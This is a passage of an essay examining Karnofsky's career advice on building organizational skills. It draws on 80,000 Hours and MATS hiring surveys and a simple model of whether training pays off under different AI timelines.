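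80,000 Hours' *The most useful skills for making a difference* gives similar advice in an FAQ, with examples. Isabelle Boemeke, a fashion model, created an online character to popularize nuclear energy. Anthropologists were vital during an Ebola outbreak because they understood how burial practices might spread the disease and how to change them. These cases show that almost any expertise can become useful, but not how often it does. Readiness is a sensible precaution, since savings and low living costs are worth having anyway, but it is a weaker reason to spend ten years on a skill with no obvious use.

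### The employer's mission

Organizational skills help an organization do more of whatever it already does. A recruiter who fills jobs twice as fast would help a pandemic-prevention group do more good, but would also help a reckless company do more damage. Karnofsky's advice to put performance ahead of mission at first therefore works well if the employer is harmless. At worst, Hannah spends a few years at her software company when she could have been more useful elsewhere. At a harmful employer, someone who performs better does more harm. The tobacco salesperson is an awkward example for this reason, since getting better at that job means selling more cigarettes.

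Karnofsky considers a beginner's yearly impact "just a rounding error" compared with what the same person can do once they are really good at something. If that is right, a beginner also does little harm, so someone who runs the office of a dubious company for a year probably changes very little. The danger comes later, when Karnofsky would have people give mission more weight but they may have a high salary, friends at work and a position they don't want to lose.

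80,000 Hours raises the question earlier, in its advice for people starting out. It says leading AI labs can offer good training, an impressive line on a résumé and a chance to learn about AI, but warns readers to think carefully about whether their work could speed up the risks from AI. Karnofsky's essay came close to this warning in its section on software engineers. He argued that helping to build powerful AI could be good if the lab put reducing risk above its other goals, released its systems cautiously and invested heavily in studying them, though he allowed that even this was debatable. He attached no such conditions to organization building, although a lab's recruiters and managers also help it move faster.

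A simple rule would be enough for most employers: beginners can ignore a dull mission, but people at any career stage should refuse seriously harmful work. AI companies are harder to judge because informed people disagree about whether they make the world safer or more dangerous. Karnofsky now works for one, so a beginner with an offer from an AI company would benefit from also asking someone without such ties.

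### How far 80,000 Hours came to agree

80,000 Hours first responded in a brief, friendly comment on the essay. The staff member who wrote it agreed with the vast majority of what Karnofsky said about which talents to develop, and guessed that he put more weight on fit than the organization did. The staff member also admitted that 80,000 Hours' own five career categories were too broad and were often overshadowed by its lists of priority paths, and could imagine adapting some of Karnofsky's more specific list.

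80,000 Hours did so in its 2023 guide to organization building. The guide lists fifteen skills: Karnofsky's twelve, with two entries split in two, plus entrepreneurship. In February 2024, 80,000 Hours launched a series on skills. The announcement, *Our new series on building skills*, credits discussions with Karnofsky and his essay, "which we broadly agree with", as part of the inspiration. It explains that many readers had come away from the site undervaluing career capital and trying to have an impact right away.

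The FAQ also makes a version of the variance claim, describing differences in usefulness between the listed skills as "probably relatively minor", while a person's fit for them probably varies substantially. Each skill on the list is broad enough to have many uses, which gives 80,000 Hours a good reason for the claim that Karnofsky's one-line version lacks. 80,000 Hours also chose the skills for their usefulness, so they should differ less in usefulness than skills in general do.

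The agreement between 80,000 Hours and Karnofsky adds only a little to the evidence. 80,000 Hours has advised many people, including some who built organizational skills at startups and then moved to nonprofits. But Karnofsky's organization was its largest funder, and it gives much the same reasons for the claim as he did.

Karnofsky's advice has remained popular at 80,000 Hours. *Serendipity, weird bets, & cold emails that actually work* (2025), its collection of career tips from sixteen podcast guests, opens with him on "kicking ass" at whatever one does. 80,000 Hours has also adopted a strategic focus on AI, which moves the organization closer to choosing a problem first. Replying to a critic of this trend, Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours agreed that there were some concerning signs of people losing sight of the good they had set out to do. She thought it was hard to pursue one way of improving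 the world with enough focus to be effective while staying open to changing one's mind about it. An organization builder who has to change direction can still use most of their skills.

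## Whether AI safety organizations need these skills, and whether there is time to build them

Employers in effective altruism were asking for organizational skills before Karnofsky wrote his essay. Todd and Duda (2018) argued in *Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism* that operations jobs were among the highest-impact roles in the movement. By 2020, the article's publisher, 80,000 Hours, had added a note calling it somewhat out of date. More people had become interested in the work, several hiring rounds had succeeded, and the remaining openings were more competitive. Someone who read the article in 2018 and then trained for two years would have faced more competition for these jobs.

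Around the start of 2022, people who hired for these organizations disagreed about whether the shortage had returned. A recruiter at Open Philanthropy could easily think of more than ten organizations or projects that were struggling to find operations staff. Someone who hired for fully remote organizations had never noticed a shortage and regularly received more than 100 applications for operations jobs. Location may explain part of the difference, since many of the struggling employers wanted people in expensive cities. The people hiring also had different jobs in mind, and those who saw a shortage were mostly missing founders, executives and chiefs of staff (who take over part of a leader's workload), not junior staff.

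### What employers say they need

For Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, 25 people at a meeting of effective altruist leaders rated how valuable it would be to recruit people with various skills over the next five years. Leadership and strategy averaged 6.8 on a seven-point scale, and several kinds of management also scored well. Technical skills mostly scored lower, and philosophical training came last at 3.0. But the question was about the whole movement, and the organizers had favored guests who dealt with its branding and funding. Such a group might well value leaders more than the head of a research lab would.

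*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, by yams, Jones and colleagues, addresses the question more directly. It draws on 31 interviews with researchers, leaders and funders, conducted in early 2024 for MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers under experienced mentors. The paper sorts the people safety teams hire into Connectors, who think up new lines of research; Iterators, who run experiments quickly; and Amplifiers, who know enough to be useful researchers but are best at communicating and managing people and projects. Amplifiers resemble Karnofsky's organization builders but have more technical knowledge than most of his twelve skills require.

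Demand for Amplifiers depended on the size of the organization. Technical organizations with fewer than 10 staff mostly wanted Iterators, because the founders could usually handle the management. Those with 10 to 30 staff wanted Amplifiers most, and the need seemed to become strong at around 20 staff. Safety teams at the big AI companies also wanted Amplifiers, but wanted Iterators more.

In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. He found that technical organizations had plenty of talented juniors but too few senior researchers to supervise them. Managing well at her software company would not qualify Hannah to be one of those supervisors, because the job takes good judgment about research. She would have a better chance at Amplifier work, such as running projects that span several organizations. Teichman found growing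 demand for this, especially in AI governance.

Ryan Kidd of MATS, interviewed on the podcast Into AI Safety, called recruiting Amplifiers the easiest gain in building the field. Most of MATS's own staff are Amplifiers, so MATS knows the work well but may be inclined to value it. A reader of Teichman's report worried that the expected jobs for Amplifiers might never appear, and asked how well the 2024 predictions had held up. MATS had not formally checked them.

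In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of AI safety organizations described the people they found hardest to hire, including great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. 80,000 Hours' 2026 career review, *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, draws on two surveys, one of its own and one by a grantmaker. Organizations in both struggled most to fill senior jobs in management and operations. One expert told 80,000 Hours that good program managers were much harder to find than researchers because fewer people wanted the job. The managers interviewed for BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* most wanted people who could lead work independently, and BlueDot's examples of such people include engineers.

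These findings depend on employers' accounts of their own difficulties, and MATS, BlueDot and 80,000 Hours all run services meant to supply the missing people. But they asked different groups in different ways, and each found that experienced people who can run things were scarce. They may become scarcer as the field grows. Some philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI risks in the coming years, and at least one AI safety nonprofit plans to go from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year.

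### Many applicants, few experienced managers

Beginners may still struggle to find work. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reviewed about three years of posts and documents on hiring in the field. Zurek writes that employers filling senior operations jobs usually want both experience and commitment to the mission, but mostly find "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors." Zurek had been in AI safety for only four months and based this point on anecdotes, though it fits what employers report about applicants.

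One organization received 670 applications for a single special projects job. The organizers of a new training program for generalists estimated that a research opening often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other openings often attract five or fewer, even when hundreds of people apply. They needed participants for their program and relied partly on anecdotes. Another hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who looked good enough to advance.

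Employers also value senior staff much more highly than junior staff. Rethink Priorities asked how much money would make up for leaving a job unfilled, and the answers averaged $272,222 for a junior job and $1.45 million for a senior one. Hiring the second-best candidate instead of the best was a smaller loss, averaging $88,737 for a junior job and $455,278 for a senior one. Respondents found these questions confusing, and their answers typically varied by a factor of 100 to 1,000. A single outlier can greatly change such an average. In an earlier survey, 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?*, one outlier raised the average value of keeping a senior hire for three years from $4.1 million to $12.8 million. The medians from 2024 are more trustworthy, and by that measure a senior hire is worth four to five times as much as a junior one.

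Experienced managers from other industries do apply, but many fail in the first rounds, often because they haven't shown that they understand AI safety or the organization's priorities. 80,000 Hours defends this requirement because senior staff sometimes have to stand in for the leaders, and because a team that thinks humanity could go extinct within ten years will spend its money differently from an ordinary nonprofit. Busy teams also hesitate to spend time teaching newcomers. The requirement is stricter for "soft" operations, such as running a fellowship or finding people to hire, than for "hard" operations such as finance and law, where an outsider can usually start without knowing the field.

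In 2024, yams and colleagues were less worried about hiring from outside the field. They thought management skills were plentiful in the wider economy, and reported that safety organizations often hired Amplifiers with little previous contact with AI safety. If that is still true, employers could ease the shortage by hiring good outsiders and teaching them about the field. Some seem unwilling to take the risk. One senior professional, for example, went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

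Employers may also be looking in too few places. Zurek wrote that almost no pools of candidates outside AI safety had experience in field-building, which means recruiting and training people for a field and connecting them. When a reader questioned this, Zurek replied that such people exist but are hard to find, partly because their job titles don't mention field-building. Another reader disagreed, pointing out that the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, was founded 130 years ago, and that labor, religious and voter registration movements have decades of experience in this work.

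For Hannah, the 2025 survey is fairly encouraging. Several of the 38 leaders said that talented people, or people with one to three years of relevant experience, could learn enough about AI from a course or fellowship to get a job outside technical research. Respondents also recommended working at startups to get operations experience. These routes might get her a first job, but not one as chief operating officer. 80,000 Hours says a strong candidate for that role might have led operations while an organization grew from a handful of people to 30, or from 30 to 100.

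### Karnofsky's advice after 2021

Karnofsky became more optimistic about openings for generalists as the field grew. His *Jobs that can help with the most important century* (February 2023) listed "other roles at AI companies" as suitable for generalists, but with "major pros and cons." He warned that whatever people did about AI, somebody would consider it useless or harmful. He also thought it was bad to rush into a mediocre fit, and better to build skills outside AI while waiting for a great one.

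In January 2024, Karnofsky wrote in *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century* that there were a good number of promising jobs for people who knew little about AI risk. He thought the employers he listed might have openings for generalists, and named project management and research as particularly useful backgrounds. But most of the jobs he listed were for engineers, researchers, security specialists and people entering policy. In October 2025, Karnofsky, by then an Anthropic employee, said on episode 226 of the 80,000 Hours podcast that nearly any skill could now help.

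These are one insider's impressions, but they match the survey evidence that openings have multiplied. More openings also weaken his original case for learning these skills outside the field, because beginners now have a better chance of learning them within it.

### Whether training pays off in time

Suppose Hannah's work can make a difference for another H years. If she joins a safety organization now, she does 1 unit of good a year, or H units in total. If she first trains elsewhere for T years, she does no good during that time but is m times as useful afterwards, for a total of m × (H − T). Training is better if m is greater than H/(H − T). The table shows how many times as useful she would have to become.

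| Length of training | Ten years left | Four years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.11 | 1.33 |
| 2 years | 1.25 | 2 |
| 3 years | 1.43 | 4 |

With ten years left, three years of training is worthwhile if it makes her at least 43% more useful, which working at a good startup could plausibly do. With four years left, she would have only one year to use what she learned, so she would need to become four times as useful. In the invented figures used earlier, great operations work was worth 3.3 times as much as good work, so going from good to great would justify the training with ten years left but not with four. Employers estimate that a senior hire is worth four to five times a junior one. Going from junior to senior would therefore justify the training in either case, but few people do that in three years.

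Hannah doesn't know how long she has. If she thinks four years and ten years are equally likely, she can expect seven years of work without training and four years with it, so training must make her 1.75 times as useful to break even. This is much closer to the ten-year figure than to the four-year one, because she would work for more years in the ten-year case. However, her work may matter more if time is short and few people are prepared. If each year counts five times as much in the four-year case, training must make her 2.5 times as useful.

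Learning inside a safety organization mostly avoids the problem, since she does some good while she learns. If she has four years left and spends three of them learning at half her usual usefulness, she must be 2.5 times as useful in the final year to make up for the lost work, compared with 4 times if she had done no good while learning. If learning takes nothing away from her work, any improvement is worth having.

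The calculation also assumes that a safety organization would hire her today. If none would, she gives up no direct work by training, and even one useful year after three years of preparation is better than none. Given how many people apply for each job, plenty of beginners probably can't get hired yet.

### How short the time might be

In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd said he had been shocked by what he heard in the San Francisco Bay Area that February. Many of the people with the best records of forecasting AI thought there could be a 10% chance that AI would automate its own research and development within the year. Jack Clark of Anthropic had put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028. Todd focused on this automation because it could sharply speed up AI progress, perhaps fitting five years of progress into one. People might still have useful work to do afterwards,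 so the time left for a career could extend beyond that point.

Todd described three scenarios: advanced AI arrives within a couple of years, it arrives in the early 2030s, or progress stalls for perhaps several decades. Some people argue for acting as if the first were true, because the world would then be least prepared and each person's help would matter most. Todd countered with the example of a student who might not graduate before advanced AI arrives in 2029. Someone with ten years in government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate, so the student may do more good by betting on having more time. He suggested that young people generally plan for the middle scenario, while established people, who have less to gain from more training, can concentrate on the fastest one.

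In February 2024, 80,000 Hours wrote that career capital was important even for people working on urgent problems, and that whether to do a PhD in machine learning didn't depend much on how soon one expected advanced AI. The second claim is hard to defend if only four years may be left, since a five-year PhD would then be useful only for the research the student did along the way. Todd, speaking for himself, still wants many young people to build career capital, but he now says the scenario has "a big effect" on how much to build.

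80,000 Hours' advice to experienced managers has also become more urgent. In its 2026 career review, it advises them to apply for jobs now and learn as they go. Todd said it was very possible to move into operations, communications or policy in a couple of months without a background in AI. That seems optimistic, given how many experienced applicants fail at the first stage by 80,000 Hours' own account.

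### Which work AI is taking over

Even with ten years left, training would be a poor use of time if AI took over the work. Employers have said more about this for engineering than for operations. Some teams at AI companies told MATS Research that their way of working had completely changed in three years, and that they were moving toward agents that build entire software features on their own. Senior engineers used these agents far more effectively than juniors because they could recognize bad code and correct it. Juniors often accepted whatever the agent produced, and the team later had to rewrite it.

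The organizations MATS interviewed expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work, and would value judgment about research and strategy, people skills, and the ability to direct AI systems more. This suggests that running experiments is more exposed to automation than managing people. AI companies also have a special reason to automate research, since doing so speeds up everything else they do. Todd estimated that once AI can do research, each company could run the equivalent of about 10 million researchers.

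The effect on demand for managers is less clear. An organization whose research is mostly automated would still need people to choose projects, deal with funders and governments, and take responsibility for the results. But it would have fewer employees to recruit, pay and coach, and those tasks make up a good part of Karnofsky's list.

Recruiting already combines human and AI labor. According to Lucia De Santis, 80,000 Hours' headhunting team in 2026 uses an AI system to search a database of more than 16,000 candidates and draw up a first list, which a human headhunter refines after talking to the hiring manager. The team ran 187 searches for 79 organizations in one quarter. According to Zurek, people who run AI safety fellowships are more skeptical of letting AI judge applications, although some use it to reject the most obvious mismatches. AI has also created work for recruiters. Applicants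 can now produce polished applications with little effort, so employers learn less from reading them and rely more on references and trial work.

Administrative work and routine bookkeeping are probably the easiest of the twelve skills to automate, and executive leadership and people management the hardest. If so, beginners may have trouble following Karnofsky's route from assistant work to events and hiring, because an assistant's first tasks are the ones an employer would most readily give to an AI agent. Hannah would probably gain more from supervising her two support staff than from getting faster at paperwork.
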